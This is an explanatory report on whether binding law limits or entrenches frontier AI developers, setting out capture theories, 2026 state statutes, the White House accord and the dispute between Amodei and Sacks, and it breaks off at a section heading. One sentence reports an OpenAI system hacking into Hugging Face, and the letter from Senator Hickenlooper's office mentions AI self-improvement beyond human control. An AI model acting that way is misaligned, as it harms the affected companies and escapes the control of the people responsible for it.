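# Whether legal constraints on AI developers entrench or limit their authority

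## What it means for law to limit or entrench an AI developer

A legal constraint on an AI developer is a rule, enforceable by a court or government agency, that forbids, requires or sets conditions on conduct by a company or government that builds AI. Legislatures usually adopt such rules to reduce the harm a developer can do. The same rules can make the developer harder to displace, because rivals must obey them too, and because customers and officials may trust a company more once it is under legal supervision. Economists, historians and political theorists have long argued about this double effect, mostly in relation to railways, banks and kings. It became a practical dispute about AI in 2026, as several of the companies that build the most capable systems asked governments to regulate them.

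People on opposite sides of that dispute both allege regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits and give the government authority to block the training or release of a model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He complained that giants can afford such rules but start-ups cannot. In July JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, had objected instead to the lack of federal rules. While signing an AI safety law, he blamed it on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI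 regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

Both charges could be true, because Sacks was talking about who can compete with the large developers, and Pritzker was talking about what those developers can get away with.

### Range of action and security of position

A developer's range of action is what it may lawfully do, such as train a model of a certain size, release it, sell it to the police or keep its test results secret. Its security of position is how hard it would be for rivals, voters or courts to take away its customers, its influence or its control of the technology. In this report, entrenchment means an increase in security, whatever happens to the range of action.

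Taxi licensing is the standard illustration of how a law can both limit and entrench a business. A city that licenses taxis typically caps fares and requires a meter and insurance, which limits what owners may do. It also keeps out any new cab without a licence. New York's transferable licences, known as medallions, sold for more than $1 million each in 2014, even though the city fixed the fares, because they protected buyers from competition. The price collapsed after Uber and similar services began carrying passengers under different rules, since the law had protected medallion owners only from other yellow cabs.

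A law can change the range of things a company may do and the security of its market position in any combination. A court that splits a company in two narrows what the company can do and weakens its hold on the market. A statute that shields developers from lawsuits widens what they can do and strengthens their position. A taxi licence narrows what its holder can do but strengthens the holder's position, and critics of AI regulation fear this combination.

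How secure a developer's position is also depends on who is challenging it, so a claim that a law entrenched a developer is incomplete unless it identifies the challenger. If a law requires every developer to publish its safety test results, the cost may discourage a small rival, which helps the established company. But plaintiffs may also use the results as evidence in a lawsuit against that company, or voters may demand stricter rules because of them.

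### What sort of power a developer has

Authority here means the ability to make decisions that others follow. A developer's authority may come from law, market position or control of a technology, and a law can reduce the authority from one source without reducing the rest.

Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing many customers to rivals. Economists assess it by market shares, margins and how easily buyers switch.

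A developer has influence over rules when it can shape the laws, technical standards and habits of officials that govern its own industry. It may gain this influence by lobbying or by knowing more than officials do, since a regulator that cannot evaluate a model on its own has to rely on the people who built it.

A developer can also have authority because it controls a capability that others need. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts cited by VandeHei and Allen say the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. For some time before the disclosure, Anthropic could decide who would learn of the weakness. Market-share figures would not have reflected this power, because the models were not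 for sale.

### The legal instruments

Lawmakers have a fairly small set of tools for restricting developers:

- Disclosure rules make a developer publish or file information, such as its methods for assessing danger or its record of serious incidents.
- Testing and audit rules require someone, either the developer or an independent outsider, to examine a model or the developer's procedures.
- Licensing obliges a developer to get official permission before it trains or releases a model.
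- Liability lets people whom an AI system has harmed recover money from the company responsible.
- Antitrust law prohibits agreements and conduct that suppress competition, and allows courts to block mergers or break companies up.
- Bans outlaw a practice or a type of system altogether.
- Limits on government use restrict what public bodies may do with AI, for instance in surveillance or war, including when a government builds the system itself.

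Most real proposals mix several kinds of legal constraint. Amodei's combines audits with something close to licensing, and adds a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. The effects of such mixtures are hard to predict, since an antitrust provision may help competitors enter the market while a licensing provision in the same bill keeps them out.

### How concentrated frontier development already is

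Very few companies can train a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In September 2026, the White House assembled leading American developers to sign a voluntary accord. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, together with Nvidia, which designs the chips on which most developers train their models. The list gives a reasonable idea of how many American companies the federal government thought it had to deal with, though it leaves out Microsoft and the Chinese developers, several of which publish models that anyone can download and adapt.

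Computing cost is the plainest reason for the small number. The American state laws described below count a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Take a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip of 2023 managed in training. The smallest qualifying run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ processor-seconds,

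or about 69 million processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour that comes to roughly $140 million, before any spending on staff, data or failed experiments. A company with 100,000 such processors would finish in about a month. A company with 1,000 would need almost eight years, by which time the model would be worthless. Newer chips bring the cost of a run of this size down, but the leading companies keep buying more of them: Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, put the spending on AI infrastructure by the firms at the White House meeting at hundreds of billions of dollars.

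Data and talent add to this. Any firm can collect text from the public web, within copyright limits, but a newcomer cannot as easily collect records of how millions of people use a chatbot, or pay specialists to write and grade difficult exercises. Few engineers have managed a training run on tens of thousands of processors, and most of those who have done so already work for a company that can provide that many.

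A newer advantage comes from the models themselves. Amodei's proposed waiting period makes sense only if developers use each model to help build its successor. A developer that keeps its best model in-house can keep using it for research while competitors cannot buy access. Withholding models in this way may be becoming more common. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

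Below the frontier, Sacks expected Amodei's rules to hurt ordinary businesses with their "long tail of small custom models" more than any would-be rival to OpenAI. Whether a rule raises a barrier to entry (a cost that a new firm must bear before it can compete with established ones) therefore depends on which market the firm is entering. A $5 million audit would add less than 4 per cent to the cost of the $140 million run above, but it would double the bill of a firm that spends $5 million on training.

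This concentration arose before any American statute on frontier models took effect, so those statutes did not cause it. Finding the same five companies in the lead a year after a new law would also reveal little about the law's effect. Measuring that effect requires comparing the number of serious competitors with the number there would have been without the law, which nobody can observe directly.

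### The law as it stood in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding statute. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates particular uses of AI and the general-purpose models behind them. Under the timetable adopted that year, the duties on providers of general-purpose models were to begin in August 2025, and the European Commission was to be able to fine them from August 2026.

In the United States, the binding rules specific to frontier models come from three states. The governors of California and New York signed theirs in late 2025, and Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws place their main duties on large developers, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law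 firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The difference matters for a developer's range of action because disclosure gives the public the developer's own account, which an auditor can contradict.

Lawyers disagree on how to characterise the three acts together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a common template that amounts to a national standard in practice, since developers operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The acts largely share definitions and core duties but differ in their administering agencies, whistleblower rules and audit requirements. A patchwork would cost more to comply with, and the added cost would burden small firms most if the laws applied to them.

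Most of these duties have not begun. California's act has applied since January 2026, but New York's amended act and the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois does not require frameworks or audits until 2028. There is no evidence yet of how the New York and Illinois laws affect competition.

Congress has passed no binding statute on frontier models. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, which President Trump rescinded soon after returning to office, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Some members of Congress have tried to displace the state laws, which is known as preemption. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft House bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have displaced them for three years. The states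 have also prepared for federal rules that stop short of preemption. Each of the three acts lets a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent, and Illinois requires that standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own.

Although there is no federal AI statute, AI developers are still subject to other laws. After an OpenAI system hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, plaintiffs brought a class action against OpenAI under a California computer-fraud statute, arguing that the system's autonomy was no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball reports both the lawsuit and the warning in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They suggest that ordinary liability law already worries these companies, though its reach will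 remain unclear until courts rule.

Duball also gives the terms of the White House accord of 29 September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised four voluntary steps, including adopting internal controls over their models' capabilities and behaviour, hiring an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and setting up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it, but the White House announced no means of enforcement, so the accord falls outside the definition of a legal constraint. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would pursue misuse of AI. He omitted the Federal Trade Commission, which polices both competition and deceptive business practices and could in principle act against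 a company that broke a public promise.

Trump told reporters that the signatories of a voluntary accord on AI standards are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The accord barely limits what they can do, and it excludes no newcomers. It is more likely to affect the security of their position indirectly, because it contains the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Congress had not begun doing so by early December, but if it ever does, it will start from terms that the leading developers have already accepted.

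Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 54 Senate seats and, on an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats, according to Mesa (2026) in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. The new members take their seats in January 2027. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) has published a letter asking the two contenders for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" that covers third-party evaluation and accountability. The letter also says the Senate should examine how to promote competition and consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves without human control. Van Hollen answered with a plan, described by Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, that combines mandatory evaluation and developer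 liability with support for the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at the largest internet platforms. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both want to restrict the leading companies while exposing them to more competition.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour light regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that result, but the vote count supports the prediction. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Hickenlooper puts the Democrats' possible total in the Senate at 56, so even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 11 to 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republicans in the House.

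## The case that regulation protects the leading developers

When David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he drew on a theory that American economists developed between 1971 and 1983, largely from the histories of oil, trucking and other regulated industries. Its central claim is that established firms often want regulation because a government can keep rivals out of a market, which the firms cannot lawfully do themselves. Sacks and several other critics think the theory fits AI well.

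### Why a small industry outbids a large public

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the government's power to coerce, which no company has, to get a subsidy, fix prices, or hold back substitute products, as butter producers wanted to do with margarine. Stigler expected established firms to want control over entry most of all, since a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but the refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery.

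Stigler gave several examples of regulators restricting entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its powers to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 per cent. The number of licensed trucking firms fell for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously, even though more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

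Stigler's explanation for why voters do not defeat such schemes is that each person loses too little to follow the issue. The oil quotas cost each of roughly 200 million Americans about $25 a year, which is too little to make anyone study oil policy, let alone change their vote over it. A refiner had millions at stake and could supply the money and organisation that political parties need as well as votes. A legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded campaigns for a more obliging successor, and could not count on the scattered people who benefited to notice the refusal.

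The number of firms in an industry also affects how easily they can organize to lobby. A lobbying campaign helps every firm in the industry, including those that paid nothing towards it, so each is tempted to let the others pay. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, traces Stigler's answer to this problem to the political economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups overcome the temptation more easily than large ones. Stigler himself presented the idea that more concentrated industries can invest more in getting legislation only as a plausible conjecture.

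Frontier AI developers are a very small group, the kind Olson argued can organise most easily. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke out for limits within hours of each other, and in the same week Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer that "there is no path forward without regulation", as VandeHei and Allen report. That day was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, so the timing does not show that they coordinated. But a group small enough to sign an accord at one meeting would have little trouble organising a campaign.

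Stigler's own evidence was mixed. It was strongest for the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to the roads. The limits were looser in states where the average rail haul was long, because trucks threatened the railways less there. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. In his study of when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, over half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

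The licensing study suggests that organised customers can resist licensing. Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock licensed them later. The leading AI developers could meet similar resistance, because many of their customers are large businesses and the investors who back smaller AI companies have a well-placed ally in Sacks. Stigler's reasoning therefore explains why the leading developers would seek protective rules, but they may not get them.

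### Why officials share out the gains

Stigler observed that an industry never gets exactly the rules it would write for itself. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned this observation into a model of the official who makes the rules.

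The official wants political support, M, which falls when the price p that consumers pay goes up and rises with the industry's profit π. Profit depends on price. It climbs as the price rises towards the level a monopolist would choose, and declines beyond it. If f(p) is the profit at each price, the official does best where

M_p + M_π f′(p) = 0, or f′(p) = −M_p / M_π.

Here M_p is the change in consumers' support when the price rises slightly, which is negative, and M_π is the change in producers' support when profit rises slightly, which is positive. The right-hand side is therefore positive, so profit would still rise if the official set a slightly higher price, which means the chosen price is below the monopoly level. This is because a small cut from the monopoly price costs producers almost nothing and pleases consumers, so the official will always make it.

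Applied to AI, Peltzman's model predicts a compromise that gives the leading developers some protection and gives consumers and small firms something too. A bill with concessions to start-ups, or duties that the leaders dislike, can still fit the theory. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because many different bills would fit it.

### How a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money

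The airlines and banks in Stigler's examples gained from rules that explicitly shut newcomers out. The proposals for AI mostly impose costs on all developers. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when a company has reason to request rules that raise its own costs too. The paper is about antitrust and conduct such as exclusive contracts and boycotts, but it notes that product standards and other government regulations can also raise rivals' costs.

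A company that cuts prices to drive out a competitor loses money first and may never recover it. If it can raise the competitor's costs instead, the competitor immediately produces less, and the company can raise its own price or take more of the market without needing deep reserves or waiting for anyone to go bankrupt. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard that the dominant firm already meets, which could exclude its rivals while costing it virtually nothing.

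Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that accept whatever price the market sets. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, meaning the cost of making one more unit. They cut back, and the dominant firm can then sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. Rearranged, their result for the size of that price rise is

price rise = k × rise in the small firms' marginal cost, where k = s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + d].

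In this formula, m is the dominant firm's market share, and s and d are the percentages by which the small firms expand supply and buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. If m is 80 per cent, s is 2 and d is 0.5, then k is 0.44. A rule that added 10 cents to the small firms' marginal cost would then raise the price by 4.4 cents, and the dominant firm would gain if its own average cost rose by less than that.

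Under the formula, k drops to about 0.07 if the dominant firm already holds 98 per cent of the market, since rivals that small barely influence the price. A company gains most by this route when its rivals are weaker than it is but still large enough to affect the price.

### A fixed cost of $50 million

Audits, safety frameworks and compliance staff are mostly fixed costs, which do not grow with sales. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that earlier models of raising rivals' costs were about variable costs. A fixed cost works differently because it does not change the cost of producing the next unit, so a small firm that stays in business has no reason to produce less. The price rises only if the cost drives some firms out or keeps others from entering.

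Suppose a rule costs every firm in a market, large or small, $50 million a year, and the price then rises by 20 cents a unit.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | 1,000 million units | 10 million units |
| Cost of the rule per unit | 5 cents | $5 |
| Extra revenue at 20 cents a unit | $200 million | $2 million |
| Change in yearly profit | +$150 million | −$48 million |

The small firm would earn $4.80 less on every unit than before the rule, and would have to close unless it had been earning more than that per unit. The large firm would pay the same bill and end up $150 million better off. A firm whose sales do not change gains from a rule whenever the price rises by more than its own cost per unit, so the large firm gains from any price rise above 5 cents.

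The price could rise by 20 cents, but this is far from certain. The small firm's exit removes about 1 per cent of supply. If the product sells for $10, buyers cut their purchases by half a per cent for each 1 per cent increase in price, and no other firm replaces the missing units, the price rises by about 2 per cent, or 20 cents. But a second large firm could easily serve the small firm's customers, and then the price would hardly move. This part of the argument is weak for AI, because several large developers already compete at the frontier and some Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download.

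The assumption of unchanged sales also matters a great deal. If the large firm had been earning $4 per unit above variable cost, losing just under 4 per cent of its sales would wipe out the $150 million.

Still, the large firm may benefit even if the price never changes. It has paid $50 million a year, or 5 cents a unit, which lowers its profits, but its position is more secure because a competitor that might have become a serious challenger has gone. The case against AI regulation can therefore hold even if prices don't rise, provided that the firms forced out or kept out would eventually have threatened the leaders.

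### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that asked openly for protection from competition would probably not get it, so the theory needs to explain how such rules attract public support. Bruce Yandle offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the expensive ones and occasionally feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

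Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" explanation is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Officials are also content, because a uniform closing rule is easy to enforce. Yandle thought such alliances succeed most often where the public has a real and widespread concern, because that concern justifies the rule.

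The theory does not require anyone to lie or conspire. The Baptists may be right about drink, and a law that enriches bootleggers can also reduce drunkenness. So even if a company would profit from an AI safety rule, the danger may be real and the rule may still work. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described his original theory as "crude".

AI is harder to fit into Yandle's account because some developers are both campaigners for regulation and businesses that could profit from it. Amodei warns of biological attacks and of a loss of human control over AI, and he also runs a company whose competitors would have to follow the rules he proposes. His sincerity is hard to judge from outside, but on Yandle's account it doesn't affect who profits.

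Yandle did think these arrangements can break down. The people who fought for a rule will fight to keep it, but new technology can leave the protected firms trapped by it. Microwave and satellite links opened markets that regulation barred AT&T, the telephone monopoly, from entering. This weakened the demand for its monopoly privileges. Frontier AI changes much faster than telephones did, so a rule that suits today's leading developers could burden them within a few years.

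### The critics of 2026

Sacks made the fixed-cost argument on 30 November, when he wrote that Amodei's proposals involve "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly labs whose product is a single family of models. His point about the long tail of small custom models extends the worked example, because an AI rule may impose costs per model instead of per company. A firm that adapts 100 small models for 100 clients might then need 100 assessments, each paid for out of one client's revenue.

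Sacks had already objected in October to a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the threshold. If 10²⁶ operations cost $140 million, as estimated earlier, a training run at the threshold would cost about $14 million and a leading one about $1.4 billion. A $5 million audit would add 36 per cent to the cost of the smaller run and less than half of one per cent to that of the larger. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, which is presumably why Sacks said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

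In the same post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A higher threshold would largely meet that complaint. VandeHei and Allen quote safety advocates who counter Sacks by saying that people can download and customise smaller models until few safeguards remain. If the advocates are right, a rule that covers small developers may be worth having, but it would still protect the large ones.

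Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, the type of company he says the rules would damage. His interest is a reason to check his figures, but the arithmetic about fixed costs holds regardless of who does it. His claim about motive is weaker. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner quotes an earlier post in which he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", but the size of a fixed cost cannot establish that Anthropic has such a strategy.

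Sacks has a better argument about the companies' motives. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, since they could simply stop if they were truly frightened. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses the market to those that don't. Amodei has made this argument himself, saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own, delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But a company that feared its technology and a company that wanted to burden its rivals would both ask for a law that binds everyone, so we can't infer a company's motive from the request.

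The contents of a proposal are better evidence. Amodei proposed a wait before a new model may help build the next, which would burden whoever is ahead the most. On the same day, OpenAI's founders argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would give followers time to catch up at each limit. Neither proposal resembles the $50 million rule, which hurts small firms most. A suspicious reader could answer that delays binding everyone also make it harder for a follower to overtake the leader, and that the government power to block training, which Amodei also suggested, could be used against a newcomer as easily as against Anthropic.

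Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist at the Washington Examiner, thinks "capture" is too generous a word. His headline claim in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (Carney, 2026) is that large companies have wanted rules before. A week later, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), he argued that the industry has no need to capture anything, since "Big Business has custody, as the father of the regulations". His argument resembles George Stigler's original theory. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler wrote of industries acquiring regulation, and did not suggest that an honest agency had to exist first and then go bad.

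Carney has made the same case about other industries since his book *The Big Ripoff* (2006), so he already held this thesis when he came to AI. His claim also depends on who wrote each bill, which has to be checked case by case. Even when a company drafts a bill, legislators may reject it or rewrite it against the company's wishes.

Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the investment firm 8VC, has criticised Anthropic even though he owns a stake in it. At a Reuters event in Austin in September, he said of the campaigns by Anthropic and OpenAI that "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) explains that he was objecting to people close to the two companies funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. In Yandle's terms, these funders were bootleggers paying for a campaign by Baptists.

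Lonsdale's warning has some added credibility because he is an Anthropic investor and would profit from any protection the company obtained. But his firm also backs many other technology companies, and stricter rules might cost them money. His complaint is more about influence over policy than about prices or market share, and a developer can have that influence even in a market with many competitors.

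Not everyone who worries that regulation will protect the leading developers opposes regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

### Why rules about a new technology may be easier to capture

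Law professor Dickinson (2026) gives the most developed academic version of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. Like Stigler, he starts from concentrated benefits and scattered costs, and he adds two features of technology law. Legislators and agencies do not know enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules unaided, so they rely on experts from the companies they are supposed to control. Agencies also tend to leave existing rules in place because the procedures for changing them are slow and legally risky. A company that shapes an early rule may therefore keep the benefit long after the technology has changed.

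Safety rules for frontier AI seem particularly exposed to both problems. The developers know the weaknesses of their unreleased models before anyone else. Much of the harm the rules are meant to prevent also lies in the future, so no large group of victims is watching the regulator the way airline passengers or bank depositors might.

Dickinson would rather leave AI to the general law of negligence, contract and fraud, which judges apply case by case to every industry. Such law is harder for lobbyists to influence, because a change made for AI companies would alter the rules for everyone else. But he argues from history and theory and does not measure the effects of AI statutes. His preferred system has fixed costs too, since a large developer can afford five years of litigation over a single accident more easily than a start-up can.

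### Companies that oppose the rules

Many of the strongest firms lobby against regulation, although they should lobby for it if it protects them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies capture governments, and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies use these arguments to prevent regulation, as Governor Pritzker complained.

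Stigler acknowledged that some rules hurt the industries they govern, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He called these cases exceptional and said his theory could explain them too, presumably because those industries had lost the political contest. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) judged the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in both its logic and the research meant to support it. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses.

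Defenders have since adopted a weaker claim that is easier to support. Peltzman came to hold a less absolute version of Stigler's view, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In this version, a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, whether or not they asked for it. For example, the United States requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and an established drug company can bear the cost of the trials far better than a small innovator can. Likewise, an audit law might leave a leading AI developer with fewer competitors even if the developer had opposed it.

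The same company can also oppose a law at one time and support it at another. Before a law passes, a developer may do best without one. Once it has hired compliance staff and built testing systems, repeal would spare newcomers expenses it has already paid. This may be why some of the industry representatives Yandle met feared losing costly rules. A developer that expects some law to pass anyway also has a reason to offer its own draft.

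These replies are reasonable, but together they make the theory consistent with a company supporting a rule, opposing it or switching sides. Salop and Scheffman's condition could make the theory testable. For each proposed rule, a researcher would first estimate how much it would add to a leading developer's unit costs and how much more the developer could then charge, and only then check which rules the developer supported. For AI, the cost estimates are still mostly guesses, and the Illinois audits that could replace some of them with real figures do not begin until 2028.

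## The case that binding law restrains the leading developers

A few companies now decide for themselves how to test their AI models, when to release them and what to tell the public. A statute would move some of those decisions to people outside the companies, which would limit the leading developers even if it also burdened start-ups. People who want binding law usually compare a regulated industry with the current one, whereas critics such as Sacks compare it with one that newcomers can enter freely.

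Dario Amodei made this case in detail in three essays in June, September and November 2026. Several writers who distrust him also want binding law, and some want more of it than he does.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Even without a statute, most leading developers publish policies on which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company that writes such a policy also interprets it and can amend it at any time.

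In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts the freedom to amend requirements as an advantage. He says when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of requirements, it tended to spend nearly all its compliance effort on items that turned out to matter little, while the list left out some of the largest risks. A statute is much harder to amend than a company's own list. For that reason, Anthropic backed only transparency laws in 2025, and he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

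A statute restrains a company because it is hard to amend. A company under commercial pressure can drop one of its own requirements, calling it misguided, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did so because the requirement was useless or because it was expensive. Dickinson objected that rigid law lets a company keep an early advantage for years, but such law also keeps early duties in place for just as long, so the objection depends on what the first rules require.

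By June, Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to legislate against. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he wrote, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

Anthropic's own behaviour shows how far a cautious company will go without a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later ones. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. No law requires the 14-day wait, so Anthropic could also drop it at any time.

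### Why one company's caution is not enough

Amodei attributes the gap mainly to competition. Suppose two companies each choose between slowing down for safety work and racing ahead. The invented figures below show one company's yearly profit in billions of dollars, after accident costs. The same figures apply to its rival.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 8 | 2 |
| Company races | 10 | 4 |

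Whatever the rival does, the company earns $2 billion more by racing. Both companies therefore race and earn $4 billion each, although they would earn $8 billion each if both slowed. Exchanging promises does not help, because each company gains by breaking its promise. A law can help, if a company that races expects to lose more than $2 billion in penalties. When the regulator catches a violator with probability q and fines it P billion dollars, the condition is

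q × P > 2.

If a violation earns a developer an extra $2 billion in profit and the regulator catches one violator in four, the fine has to exceed $8 billion to deter it. California's frontier-model act, which mostly requires disclosure, caps its penalty at $1 million a violation, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the smallest training run it covers. A large developer could pay a fine of that size and still profit from the violation. A regulator that blocks a model's release removes the extra profit directly, because the company cannot sell the model.

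The same table would describe two oil producers deciding whether to keep to a price-fixing agreement. They too would earn more if both held back, and would welcome a government that punished cheating. The difference is that the public gets fewer accidents when AI developers hold back, but higher prices when oil producers do. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. He presumably meant antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

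He also argues that a single reckless company can endanger everyone, however careful the others are. If five companies each ran the same small risk of causing a disaster, one that eliminated its own risk would cut the total by only about a fifth, and by less if its customers moved to a careless rival. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the September essay, quotes an earlier Anthropic statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else. Downes doubted that Amodei's measures would deal with the danger.

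Amodei (2026) thinks competition can improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But this works only on companies that want the same recruits or whose customers care about the same things. Amodei also admits that it works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that copying Anthropic helps only as far as Anthropic's own standards are good enough, and he considers them "woefully inadequate".

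The collective-action argument is weakest for foreign developers, because Congress cannot fine a Chinese developer that keeps racing. Stanton reports that Amodei would slow Chinese developers by other means. The United States would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and crack down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. These measures might make a domestic slowdown feasible. They would also protect the leading American developers from some of their most serious competitors, making their position more secure while the rest of the package restricted what they could do.

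### What Amodei asks for

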